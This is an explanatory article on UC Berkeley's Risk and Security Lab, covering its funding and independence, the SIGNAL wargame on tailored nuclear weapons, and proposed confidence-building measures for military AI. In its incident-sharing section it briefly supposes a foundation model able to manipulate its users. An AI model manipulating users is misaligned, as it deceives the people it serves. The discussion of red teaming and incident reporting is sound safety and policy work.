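# The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab: Wargaming and Research on AI, Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control

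## How the lab began, who pays for it and who it works with

The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (BRSL) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy. The political scientist Andrew Reddie launched it in 2022. Its researchers study how new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), affect the danger of war between major powers and the chances of controlling nuclear weapons. They also teach, train officials and run the wargames that the lab is best known for. The university called the lab a "medium-sized academic research organization" in a job advert, *Program Director (5214C)* (2026).

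### Why study nuclear war with games

A wargame is a structured game in which players make decisions in a conflict or crisis and face the consequences within the game. They may sit around a table as the cabinet of an invented country or play online against strangers. Armed forces have long used wargames to train officers and try out plans. Reddie and his colleagues want to use them as evidence, which is more demanding.

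They turn to games because the usual evidence does not exist. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but Japan had no nuclear weapons, and no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war. Researchers therefore cannot learn whether a new kind of missile makes nuclear use more likely by comparing past nuclear wars with and without it. Cold War crises offer some guidance, but a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories told Sandia Lab News that even Cold War concepts are hard to apply today because countries are so much more interconnected.

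Reddie and the nuclear engineer Bethany Goldblum argued in a March 2023 essay that wargames fill the gap only if they are designed to do so. The Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance summarized the essay in its *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024). Policymakers already use wargames to judge how to deter an attack on Taiwan, or whether to put decision-support algorithms into nuclear command. But most wargames, they wrote, are descriptive or correlational studies and cannot show cause and effect. Goldblum had also complained in Route Fifty's *Can data-rich war games improve decisions?* (2019) that traditional games yield so little data that people often call wargaming "an art rather than science". If a dozen experts play a scenario once and it ends in a nuclear strike, nobody can tell whether the available weapons, the players' personalities or chance produced the result.

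They favor experimental wargames as the remedy. Researchers run the same game many times, assign players at random to different versions of it, and change one factor between the versions. A difference in outcomes is then evidence that the factor matters. This does not settle how far the results hold in the real situation the game represents (external validity), because players know that no city will be destroyed.

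A recurring term in the lab's work is strategic stability, a state in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis. It usually depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. A technology that undermines this confidence, for example by making hidden submarines easier to find, can push a frightened government toward using its weapons before it loses them.

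Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, are the systems through which leaders receive warning and give nuclear orders. In the United States they form a "system of systems" with more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. Some components, such as early-warning sensors, already use simple forms of AI. The federation expects that AI may spread to decision-support tools as confidence in it grows. Since no existing model can reproduce the whole system in a real crisis, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" for understanding what AI might do there.

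### From the Project on Nuclear Gaming to the lab

The lab's method predates its founding. In September 2017 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, gave Berkeley money to study nuclear weapons with low explosive yields or unusual effects. In *University of California, Berkeley*, its list of grants to the university, the foundation expressed concern that such weapons could "lower the nuclear threshold", either because they had new military uses or because using them would carry fewer bad consequences. The grant was one of eight, totaling $3 million, on the nuclear dangers of new technology. Berkeley received $500,000 over two years, according to slides by the Project on Nuclear Gaming, the team that took up the work.

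That team included people from Berkeley and from Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, two of the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Its Berkeley members came from computer science, nuclear engineering, political science and the Goldman School. The team built SIGNAL, a three-player online game about nuclear-armed countries. The game's online platform was in development from May 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *SIGNAL wins 'best student game'*. Reddie was on the team and had also held posts at Sandia and at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research. When he founded the lab, he brought a method, collaborators and a working game, all of which other institutions had helped to pay for or build.

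Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave $1.86 million to start the lab and explained its reasons in *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*. The charity considered the risks from advanced military technology important and neglected, and few non-governmental organizations worked on them explicitly. It thought Berkeley's people were unusually well placed to influence policy. It also saw the lab as a way to build up the field, because alumni would take their concern about these risks into jobs in the US government, the national laboratories and leading technology companies. It expected the lab to criticize government programs where they deserved it.

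Because the lab was new, Founders Pledge relied largely on the track record of scholars affiliated with it. They had helped shape the Project on Nuclear Gaming, worked with the State Department's arms control bureau on the stability risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and collaborated with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on confidence-building measures for military AI. Such measures are steps, usually voluntary, that lower the risk that a misunderstanding leads to conflict. The charity also interviewed outside defense and national security experts before deciding. It recommended no further funding at that point, although it believed the lab could use much more money.

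### People, research and teaching

Reddie is the lab's founder and an associate research professor at the Goldman School. Founders Pledge named three faculty directors to lead the lab with him: Janet Napolitano, who was US Secretary of Homeland Security and later president of the University of California; Michael Nacht, a former assistant secretary of defense; and Chris Hoofnagle, a law and technology scholar who has written on quantum technology. Leah Walker, the lab director, came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and was assistant director in April 2024. She studies emerging defense technologies and nuclear weapons. Jane Darby Menton, a research scholar, wrote her doctoral thesis on the Iran nuclear deal. Tracy, a senior research scholar, studies how people's expectations of new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, shape how governments develop and regulate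 them.

In its 2024 report, BISG divided the lab's research into three areas. "Defense Analysis and Strategy" covers alliances, Chinese and Russian forces, and particular systems such as undersea sensors and the plutonium cores of warheads. "Technology, Governance, and (Inter)national Security" covers arms control, the governance of military and commercial AI, and the testing of technology for safety. "Industrial Policy and Strategic Competition" covers export controls, the defense industry, and the role of commercial space companies in war. AI projects appear in all three. This is a wide range for a group of its size, and the wargames are only one part of it. BISG credited the lab with 19 journal articles in 2023, though from the publications in the same report, that count seems to include short commentary.

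Students in the lab's Nuclear Policy Working Group spent the 2023–24 academic year compiling an encyclopedia of arms control agreements. Reddie hosted a five-part podcast on wargaming. In summer 2025 the lab held a bootcamp on AI red-teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. By January 2026 the lab was hiring a director for the Next Frontier Seminar, a program with its own fellows. UC Berkeley expected the director to run the seminar and raise money for it.

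When the lab launched, Founders Pledge described it as part of Napolitano's Center for Security in Politics, with a dual affiliation to the Goldman School and the School of Information. By April 2024 the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance (BISG) was describing the lab as its own. The center and BISG are almost certainly the same body under an old and a new name. *Napolitano heads bipartisan UC Berkeley talk about how to improve security* (Hicks, 2021) described the center as a new initiative at the Goldman School, and it received $250,000 in April 2021, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2021). BISG has the same founder and the same home, and in March 2023 it ran a student course called "Security in Politics". Reddie's profiles, including Sandia National Laboratories' *Andrew Reddie*, still use the older name.

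BISG still exists. UC Berkeley's *Executive Director, Institute for Security and Governance (5219C) #84568* (2026), a March advertisement for a new head of staff, does not mention the lab among the institute's activities. In January the university had described the lab as part of the Goldman School, without mentioning BISG. It is therefore safest to describe the lab as part of the Goldman School in 2026, though its tie to BISG may continue or may have loosened.

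### Government and international partners

The lab works with government mostly through training and meetings. BISG wrote in its 2024 report that the lab was already giving courses to US military and government security officials and planned to adapt them for officials in Taiwan. These courses use tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. The lab's connection with the State Department also continued after the launch. In October 2023 the lab hosted a workshop on the future of arms control, and Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary responsible for the subject, spoke at the public event that followed.

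On April 27, 2023, BISG signed what it described as the first cooperative research and development agreement between the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and an academic institution. The lab is not a party to the agreement, but BISG named it as one of several campus groups the partnership would work with, alongside the CITRIS Policy Lab and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. That August, an FBI delegation came to Berkeley for three days of workshops on AI and data privacy, which also covered the oversight of simulations and wargaming.

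The lab has worked more directly with UNIDIR. It held two wargaming sessions at the institute in December 2023 to introduce the UN to new ways of exploring a problem. UNIDIR was also a partner in one of the lab's three workshops that year; the others were with OpenAI and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. In October 2026, a $100,000 grant went to continuing the Asilomar Dialogues, a series on AI and nuclear risk, with the lab and UNIDIR. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists annual meetings, working groups in Geneva and tabletop exercises among the planned activities, which are intended to feed recommendations into UN processes.

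The lab is also working with other non-governmental groups, the Arms Control Association and the European Leadership Network, on a project called Firebreaks, which seeks specific policies to limit the dangers of AI in nuclear operations. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* explains that the partners consider the usual answer, keeping a "human in the loop", necessary but too abstract to prevent every kind of accident. They plan to draw up a menu of measures, test them on the American case with methods that include tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there. Carnegie pays for the project.

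### How independent is it?

Founders Pledge expected the lab to "not shy away from criticizing government programs", and called this a significant advantage over institutions that rely on government money, such as federally funded research and development centers. It cited Reddie's work on hypersonic missiles, in which he faulted policymakers for exaggerating what the weapons can do.

The lab's published grants are consistent with the claim, since all the backers are private. After the seed money, Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists targeted grants from the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. The Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that in September 2025 it approved $500,000 in core support over two years, to set up a Carnegie Nuclear Security Initiative at the lab that will do research and train new specialists. A month later the Berkeley Risk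 and Security Lab (2025) announced a project with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. If agencies pay for the courses their officials take, the lab also has some government income, though not from research grants.

The earlier work fits this contrast less well. Sandia and Livermore are federally funded research and development centers, the type of institution with which Founders Pledge compared the lab. The Nuclear Science and Security Consortium was also a member of the Project on Nuclear Gaming. The consortium is a university program sponsored by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, and BISG lists it among the supporters of Reddie's research. Government money and laboratories thus helped produce the experiment behind much of the lab's reputation, and that experiment concerned a type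 of weapon in which the agency has an obvious interest. The independence that Founders Pledge described therefore began in 2022 at the earliest, though none of this is evidence that anyone distorted the results.

A lab can also depend on a government for access and jobs for its students. The charity valued the lab for its access to officials and its willingness to criticize them, but each can make the other harder to maintain. Researchers who train officials, invite them to speak and hope they will hire their students have something to lose by criticizing them harshly. Reddie and Goldblum have continued to disagree with prevailing opinion since the launch. They wrote in March 2023 that alarm over Russia's hypersonic missiles in Ukraine was misplaced, and in their essay on wargaming they told a community full of government analysts that it "can and should do better". Both are real criticisms,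 but neither would alienate many of the lab's friends in Washington.

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, the lab's first large backer, was to join the lab's external advisory board "to help ensure the organization stays true to its mission". By late 2023, as Ruhl noted in *Election Candidate*, he was managing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, the source of the lab's targeted grants. Donors often want such a seat, and an advisory board does not normally run anything, but the seat gave Founders Pledge a voice in the lab's direction. Carnegie's core grant matters partly because it makes the lab less reliant on Founders Pledge.

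## The SIGNAL experiment: do smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely?

Reddie and his colleagues made the case for the SIGNAL experiment in *Science* in 2018. They released the online game to the public in May 2019, and Reddie told AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, that data collection would end that fall. The main results appeared in print in 2023, a year after the lab opened.

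### The proposal and an early objection

*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) argued that cheap game-development software and cloud computing had made it practical to run experimental wargames online with many players. According to *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020), such a game needs, besides repetition and control, software that records what players do, experimenters who stay out of the play, and a scenario just realistic enough for the research question.

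The obvious concern is whether the players resemble real decision-makers. In *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019) objected that players who don't can produce results that are statistically significant but irrelevant. *Science* printed the objection alongside a reply from the 2018 team. Lakkaraju and colleagues, citing that reply, called the difference between experts and other players "an empirical question that should be tested". They added that an experimental wargame is not meant to predict what people would do in a real crisis.

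This answers only part of the objection, because it does not establish external validity. A government wants to know whether a difference between two groups of players would also appear among presidents, and more games with the same kind of player cannot show that.

### How SIGNAL works

The team built SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, to study tailored nuclear weapons, which are designed for a particular effect, such as a low explosive yield or an electromagnetic pulse. The dispute over these weapons goes back to the 1950s and revived in 2018, when the US government announced a new low-yield warhead, the W76-2. Supporters think a small weapon helps deter a limited nuclear attack by giving a country a believable way to respond. Critics fear that leaders will be more willing to use a less destructive weapon. They also point out that a country under attack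 cannot tell what an incoming missile carries and may assume it is a more destructive weapon.

In SIGNAL, three players lead the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons, or "hexes". Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has only conventional forces, and gets slightly better access to resources and a bonus point at the end. The countries are named after colors so that players don't just act out what they think Moscow or Beijing would do.

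The game has five rounds, and the rules in the *SIGNAL Game Manual* by Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2020) divide each round into three phases:

- **Signaling.** Players have up to five minutes to place tokens on the hexes where they might act and to lay action cards face down, at a cost of one coin per card. Opponents can see whether a card is nuclear, conventional or for building, but not which card it is. A token may be a bluff. Players also trade and chat, in public or in private, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.
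- **Action.** Players take turns in random order, with 45 seconds for each move. They can play only the cards they have laid down, and only on hexes they have marked.
- **Upkeep.** Players collect income, make sure they can feed their population and get all their cards back, including the nuclear ones.

At the end of the game, the software ranks the players on three goals: keeping their territory, gathering resources and coins, and owning towns, cities and bases. The best player on each goal gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. Fixed rules and published probabilities determine every outcome, so the game needs no umpire. In their March 2023 essay *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie treat umpires as a source of bias, because umpires can steer a game toward the result a sponsor wants.

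According to the manual, a high-yield nuclear card destroys the target hex and two of its neighbors for the rest of the game, though the 2023 article gives the total as six hexes. A low-yield card destroys one hex. An electromagnetic pulse card temporarily disables infrastructure. None of the nuclear cards can fail, whereas an infantry attack on a defended military base succeeds only 28% of the time.

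The control and treatment games differed only in the nuclear weapons available to Green and Purple. They had only high-yield weapons in the control games, and had low-yield and electromagnetic pulse weapons as well in the treatment games. Players came from a convenience sample, a pool kept by Berkeley's Experimental Social Science Laboratory, and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that most of the recorded sessions used paid players, although about a third of all players were unpaid members of the public.

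### The result of the games

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analyzed 425 games, 209 of them control games and 216 treatment games. They used logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome. If p is the probability that players use a nuclear weapon in a game, and x is 1 when tailored weapons are available and 0 when they are not, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

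The constant, b₀, is 0.981, so the odds of nuclear use in the control games are e^0.981, or 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73%. The coefficient for tailored weapons, b₁, is 0.021, with a standard error of 0.218. Adding tailored weapons therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.02, which leaves the probability at about 73%. The 95% interval for this odds ratio runs from about 0.67 to 1.57, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points in the probability of nuclear use to a rise of about 8.

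The table gives the main comparisons. The counts and percentages are calculated from the coefficients that Reddie and Goldblum published.

| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons added | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 152 of 209 (73%) | 158 of 216 (73%) | 0.021 (0.218) |
| Game: any nuclear use before the last round | 127 of 209 (61%) | 142 of 216 (66%) | 0.214 (0.202) |
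| Game: any high-yield use | 149 of 209 (71%) | 149 of 216 (69%) | −0.110 (0.212) |
| Survey: any nuclear use recommended | 34 of 104 (33%) | 67 of 104 (64%) | 1.316 (0.293) |
| Survey: high-yield use recommended | 34 of 104 (33%) | 21 of 104 (20%) | −0.652 (0.322) |
| Survey: nuclear use as top recommendation | 9 of 104 (9%) | 16 of 104 (15%) | 0.652 (0.442) |

Players know that the game ends after round five, so they can launch a nuclear strike in that round without fear of retaliation. Reddie and Goldblum therefore repeated the analysis without the last round, as the second row shows. The coefficient rose from 0.021 to 0.214, and a coefficient of 0.214 means that the odds are 24% higher. But it is about the size of its standard error, and a difference of five points between groups this small could easily be chance.

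Reddie and Goldblum also ran the analysis by player instead of by game and again got a coefficient of 0.021, but this doesn't independently confirm the first result. The constant is also the same, and the log likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, is exactly double. Marking both nuclear players as users in every game that went nuclear would produce these figures, because it amounts to counting each game twice.

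### The survey found a large effect

Reddie and Goldblum also put similar choices to survey respondents to compare their answers with the game's results. Each respondent advised the leader of an invented country through three events: a rival's plan to build a military base nearby, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. The comparison uses 208 respondents, half of whom could choose tailored weapons and faced an adversary that also had them.

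Here, the share of respondents who recommended nuclear use at some point roughly doubled with tailored weapons, from about 33% to 64%, a statistically significant increase. The article's text gives the coefficient as 1.136, but its table has 1.316. The table must be right, because its other figures fit only 1.316. When Reddie and Goldblum describe respondents with tailored weapons as about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons, they are comparing odds rather than shares of respondents.

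A difference in consequences may explain why the survey showed a much larger effect than the game. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) note in *Wargames as Data* that survey respondents face few consequences for their answers and may describe their ideals instead of what they would do. A SIGNAL player who launches a nuclear strike, by contrast, may face one in return.

The longer list of options could also account for much of the effect, without any change in how people feel about nuclear war. Respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and the treatment gave them three kinds of nuclear weapon to choose from instead of one. If people picked each kind independently, with the 33% chance seen in the control group, about 70% of them would pick at least one, compared with the 64% who actually did.

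The rankings support the same conclusion. The effect of tailored weapons shrank as Reddie and Goldblum narrowed their analysis from respondents' top five recommendations to the top three and then to the first choice, where it was no longer significant. They take this to mean that respondents may ultimately prefer other measures, but that tailored weapons put nuclear use "squarely on the table". That interpretation seems fair, and it is a much weaker claim than saying that tailored weapons double nuclear use.

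### Substitution, sex and expertise

Both sides of the debate expect small weapons to replace large ones to some extent. Reddie and Goldblum report support for this from both methods, but only the survey provides much. Recommendations of high-yield use fell from 33% to 20% when respondents had tailored alternatives. In the games, the share with at least one high-yield strike went from 71% to 69%, which is no detectable change. (The control figure should match the 73% for all nuclear use, since those players had no other nuclear weapon. The three-game gap is unexplained but too small to matter.)

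Players used some kind of nuclear weapon in 158 of the treatment games and a high-yield weapon in 149, so nuclear use stopped at the tailored weapons in only about nine. This gives little support to the hope that a small nuclear exchange would stay small. Players may still have used tailored weapons in place of some high-yield ones, but the measure would not show this, because it records only whether anyone used a high-yield card and not how many were used.

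The findings about who uses nuclear weapons are less certain. Women's odds of being the first to use one were about 28% lower than men's, which Reddie and Goldblum note conflicts with earlier survey research that found women just as hawkish as men. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had odds about 26% lower, but that result is significant only by a loose standard. Work experience in national security made no clear difference to first use. In the survey, women were more likely than men to recommend nuclear use, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results for political views also differed between the game and the survey. High-yield use was less common in games with more right-leaning players, while conservative survey respondents recommended nuclear use more often. The article's tables contain nearly fifty such demographic estimates, and a few would look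 significant by chance, so the result for women should be tested again before anyone relies on it.

### What follows for nuclear policy

Reddie and Goldblum conclude that the game and the survey together give "limited support" to the idea that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. In their essay they call it "some support". Lakkaraju, one of the game's developers at Sandia, reports "no statistically significant difference in nuclear use" within SIGNAL in a set of slides, *Experimental Wargaming and Simulations* (2023). Lakkaraju's description is the better one for the game, because the support comes from the survey, the method that the team built SIGNAL to improve on.

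The results also don't show that tailored weapons are harmless. With 425 games, the team had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if tailored weapons raised nuclear use by about 11 percentage points or more. The experiment could have missed a smaller effect that would matter enormously in the real world.

A bigger problem is that 73% of SIGNAL games went nuclear even when players had only high-yield nuclear weapons, though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An experiment on whether smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely should start with players who are reluctant to use any, because a smaller option can do little to change the behavior of players who already accept high-yield ones. Most SIGNAL players were not reluctant, and the rules help explain why. Nuclear cards always work, the conventional defense card does not stop them, and players get them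 back every round. Because the score depends on rank, wrecking a neighbor's country can help a player as much as building up their own. The attacker also has no voters, allies or fallout to worry about.

The known ending is a smaller part of the explanation. Of the 310 games that went nuclear, 41 did so only in the last round, so 63% of all games had gone nuclear before then. Excluding the last round does not fully solve the problem, because a player who expects the game to end in round five may already be less cautious in round four. Ending the game at a random moment would work better.

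There are also questions about the sample. *SIGNAL Post-Mortem* (Whetzel 2020) reports that the team recorded about 900 games in six months, of which only about 430 were usable. Reddie and Goldblum kept a game only if it lasted at least three rounds, nobody left and everyone completed the demographic survey. If people tend to quit after a nuclear strike destroys their country, those rules exclude the games most relevant to the study. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, which suggests that the exclusions didn't distort the comparison between them, but the 73% could still be biased. Many people must also have played more than once, since 900 three-player games have 2,700 seats and Whetzel counted only about 1,100 sign-ups. The analysis treats every game as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published figures suggest. Whetzel and colleagues also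 describe team members sometimes joining games when too few players were online, which seems to conflict with the rule that experimenters should stay out.

Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had degrees, relevant knowledge or national security jobs. This is some evidence against the 2019 objection, but a degree doesn't give a player the experience of a defense minister. Reddie has moved some way toward the critics. In a podcast interview, *Wargaming’s Past, Present, and Future with Andrew Reddie* (McBrien, Reddie and Patja, 2024), he said he was "fairly sympathetic" to using players who resemble the people who handle the problem in real life, but added that no three-star general will play the same game a hundred times.

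Two design features also limit what SIGNAL can add to the debate over the W76-2. Green and Purple always had the same weapons, so the results do not show what happens when only one side acquires tailored weapons. The game also leaves out much of what critics fear could lead a country to misread an attack. Players cannot tell a low-yield card from a high-yield one before someone plays it, but they can always tell a nuclear card from a conventional one, and they never have to decide what to do while an unidentified missile is in the air. SIGNAL therefore mainly tests whether people find small nuclear weapons more tempting, and provides much less evidence on whether such weapons make misreading an attack more likely.

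### Later work on method

Since then the group has written more about how to design wargames than about tailored weapons. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (2022), explained how the principles of experimental design shaped the game. *Wargames as Data* describes a "trilemma" in which a designer wants a game to answer a research question, resemble the real world and hold the players' attention, but each goal interferes with the others. Realistic detail makes it harder to isolate a cause. A very simple game is easy to analyze, but it bores players, who then make careless moves. Giving players more choices makes a game more interesting, but researchers then have to run more games to find an effect.

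In one of the paper's examples, SIGNAL players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, even though the countries were invented. Because of these associations, a new map might produce different results.

Reddie and colleagues apply the same test to other people's games. In the International Crisis War Game, teams of experts spend three hours responding to an adversary whose moves are fixed in advance. This makes the games easy to compare, but the players' decisions cannot change the story. Island Intercept uses the United States and China as its two sides and lets them respond to each other, which is more engaging but may encourage players to caricature the countries. Reddie and colleagues argue that wargames in general strike a better balance than surveys or computer models, and work best alongside them. They also report early results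 from their own study of cyber deterrence, in which players seemed less willing to threaten a cyberattack when the threat might reveal their capabilities.

The paper is an accepted manuscript for a book and appears to be the same work as "Cyber Wargames as Synthetic Data", a chapter by the same five authors in Georgetown University Press' *Cyber Wargaming* (2024). A US Army major who reviewed the book for Air University Press considered the chapter one of its strongest.

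Reddie and Goldblum published their data and code for SIGNAL, and in their essay they invited others to repeat the study or change the game. They also announced a comparison of SIGNAL's board, online, tabletop and survey versions, which would help show how much the format affects the result. Neither that comparison nor an independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026. Critics have addressed wargaming more broadly. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025), Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar urged caution about bringing AI, data-driven models and simulation into military wargames. Reddie's own teaching slides, *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, still list the choice of players, their number and the difference between digital and physical games as open questions.

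## Confidence-building measures for AI and the future of arms control

Alongside its wargames, the lab studies what rivals can tell each other in advance to reduce guesswork. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, or CBMs. Leaders might, for example, have to decide how to respond to an unidentified missile, a situation that players of SIGNAL never face, and a wrong guess could start a war that neither side wanted.

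### The Cold War model

The best-known confidence-building measure is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963. They used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules for their navies at sea, including notice of exercises. Thirty-five countries agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to notify each other of major military activities and let others observe them. Puscas's UNIDIR report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how these voluntary steps became stricter. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm made some of them verifiable, and the 1990 Vienna Document added annual exchanges of military information.

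None of these measures capped the number of weapons. A treaty that does so requires each side to accept a limit and verify that the other is keeping to it, which is hard with missiles and much harder with software that anyone can copy. CBMs demand less of governments than such a treaty. Two governments can start without waiting for others, revise a measure when the technology changes, and drop it without breaking a treaty. A government can adopt some CBMs alone.

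The drawback is that a government can also ignore a CBM when it matters most. Countries therefore disagree about what CBMs are for. Puscas reports that in UN talks on autonomous weapons, some countries insist that CBMs must not replace a binding treaty. Others, including Russia and Türkiye, have supported CBMs without tying them to one.

### The workshop with OpenAI

The lab and OpenAI's Geopolitics Team held a workshop on CBMs for AI in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings, appeared that August. Its 23 named authors include staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and researchers from policy institutes such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Centre for the Governance of AI. People from government also took part, and some participants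 chose to remain anonymous. None of the named authors listed a Chinese or Russian affiliation, so these ideas for cooperation between rivals came largely from one side.

The workshop dealt with foundation models, AI systems that developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. They include large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce it. Participants considered several ways in which such models could make conflict more likely:

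- A system could malfunction and cause an accident.
- Leaders or operators could use a system badly and escalate a crisis inadvertently.
- Uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave could keep a country from signaling its intentions clearly.
- A model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.
- Faked content could interfere with diplomacy. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender.

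The group left out cyber risks, on the grounds that they deserved a forum of their own.

Shoker and colleagues drew their evidence mostly from older technology. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to their account, the ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian but kept quiet because he trusted the machine more than himself. The case shows how people can defer to a computer in a crisis, but not how often they would defer to an LLM. The participants acknowledged that the risks from foundation models were still "nascent or empirically unconfirmed".

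The proceedings record ideas and state that their claims do not represent the views of any author's employer, so the participation of Anthropic and Microsoft staff does not mean that those companies endorsed the measures. The proceedings also report no trial of any measure, although the lab had a suitable method in experimental wargaming. For example, researchers could give a hotline to half the groups in a wargame and compare how often groups with and without one escalate.

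### Five proposals and their limits

The participants settled on six kinds of measure. The first, a crisis hotline, would extend the links that governments already keep for military emergencies. After an alarming move, one government could ask another whether a person or a machine was responsible. In calmer times, governments could explain which actions would cross a red line.

A hotline works only if the other side answers. In the same month as the workshop, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States. One researcher whom Shoker and colleagues quote thought that American officers try above all to avoid escalation, while Chinese officers try to avoid blame for a mistake. With three major military powers, one might also exploit a crisis conversation between the other two.

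Model cards, system cards and transparency reports explain what a system is for, where it fails and what testers found. For military systems, the participants wanted them to cover the danger of operators relying on the system too much, which would help outsiders interpret an accident. Companies and ministries can publish these documents without giving outsiders access to the model, so they reveal few secrets. But without that access, outsiders struggle to check them, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cited a count by Concordia, a group that follows AI safety in China, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

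The proceedings also contain a more modest idea that is not on the list of six. Governments could describe how they test and approve military AI, or just name the officials who must approve a worrying capability. This would reveal almost nothing about the technology and might be easier to agree on than most of the other measures.

Content provenance and watermarks are meant to show where an image, recording or text came from. An industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC writes standards for attaching a cryptographic record of a file's origin and later edits. A watermark is a pattern within the content itself. In text, a model can favor unusual sequences of words that a detector recognizes.

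Developers would do most of this work, but governments could promise, even unilaterally, to use such tools in their own diplomacy. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text, that compressing an image can sometimes remove its watermark, and that a forger can add one to genuine content. They also concede that some governments like certain technologies because nobody can trace their use. A promise to label official material would do little to stop a government that wants to deceive.

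Joint red teaming and table-top exercises would bring together rivals, or at least their experts. In red teaming, they would probe a model for dangerous abilities, which often requires little knowledge of machine learning. In a table-top exercise, they would learn about each other's emergency procedures. UNIDIR or NATO's cyber defense center could host these exercises. The NATO center already runs an annual exercise, Locked Shields, which drew more than 2,000 people from 32 countries in 2022. But those countries mostly trust each other already, and the participants admitted that even a simulation can be hard to organize where trust is low.

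In dataset and evaluation sharing, AI companies would pool questions that a model should refuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and tests of whether it does. Small companies that cannot hire many experts would benefit most. American export controls are one obstacle. They restrict the sharing of some weapons-related information with foreigners, so many companies test only with uncontrolled information. Refusals also protect only against dangers that someone has already identified, which would not include a new toxic compound discovered by a model.

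Shoker and colleagues argue that such exchanges are possible because research on a model's safety is separate from research on its performance, so rivals can share the first and keep the second. The two overlap, though. They describe red teaming of foundation models as largely a search for capabilities, which are what governments most want to hide. Testing whether a model refuses to explain a weapon is close to testing whether it could explain one. Companies can often share the test questions and withhold the answers, but this would be harder for two defense ministries.

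### Incident sharing, from the workshop to the Paris Call

The remaining proposal, incident sharing, has come closest to becoming an international commitment. Airlines, hospitals and cybersecurity teams already report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. The participants proposed a similar database for international security incidents involving foundation models, perhaps focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behavior.

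They could not agree on what to report. A model found to be capable of manipulating its users or designing a biochemical agent might count as an incident, and so might a large disinformation campaign by people using an ordinary model. The first calls for a warning to other developers about a capability and the second for a warning about an adversary, so the same recipients may not need both.

Participants discussed several options for who should receive the reports. The simplest was an informal meeting between companies that already know each other. The most ambitious was an international body like the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. It would need money, staff and a reputation for neutrality. Another option was to create new offices within existing government agencies. Two breakout groups independently brought up an "IAEA for AI", after the agency that inspects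 civilian nuclear programs, though the proceedings call the analogy potentially problematic.

The hardest problem is giving companies and governments a reason to report failures. A company that admits one may expose trade secrets or its users' data, and give competitors and regulators an argument against it. A government that admits one reveals to its rivals which systems it has and how they fail. Anonymous reports, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties reduce the risks for companies, but they help governments less because a rival's intelligence service may still work out whose system failed. The participants suggested rewarding cooperation with access to shared data, but recognized that this might not persuade the United States or China, which have plenty of their own. Aviation is an imperfect precedent because accident investigators have legal powers over airlines, but nobody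 has such powers over a rival's armed forces.

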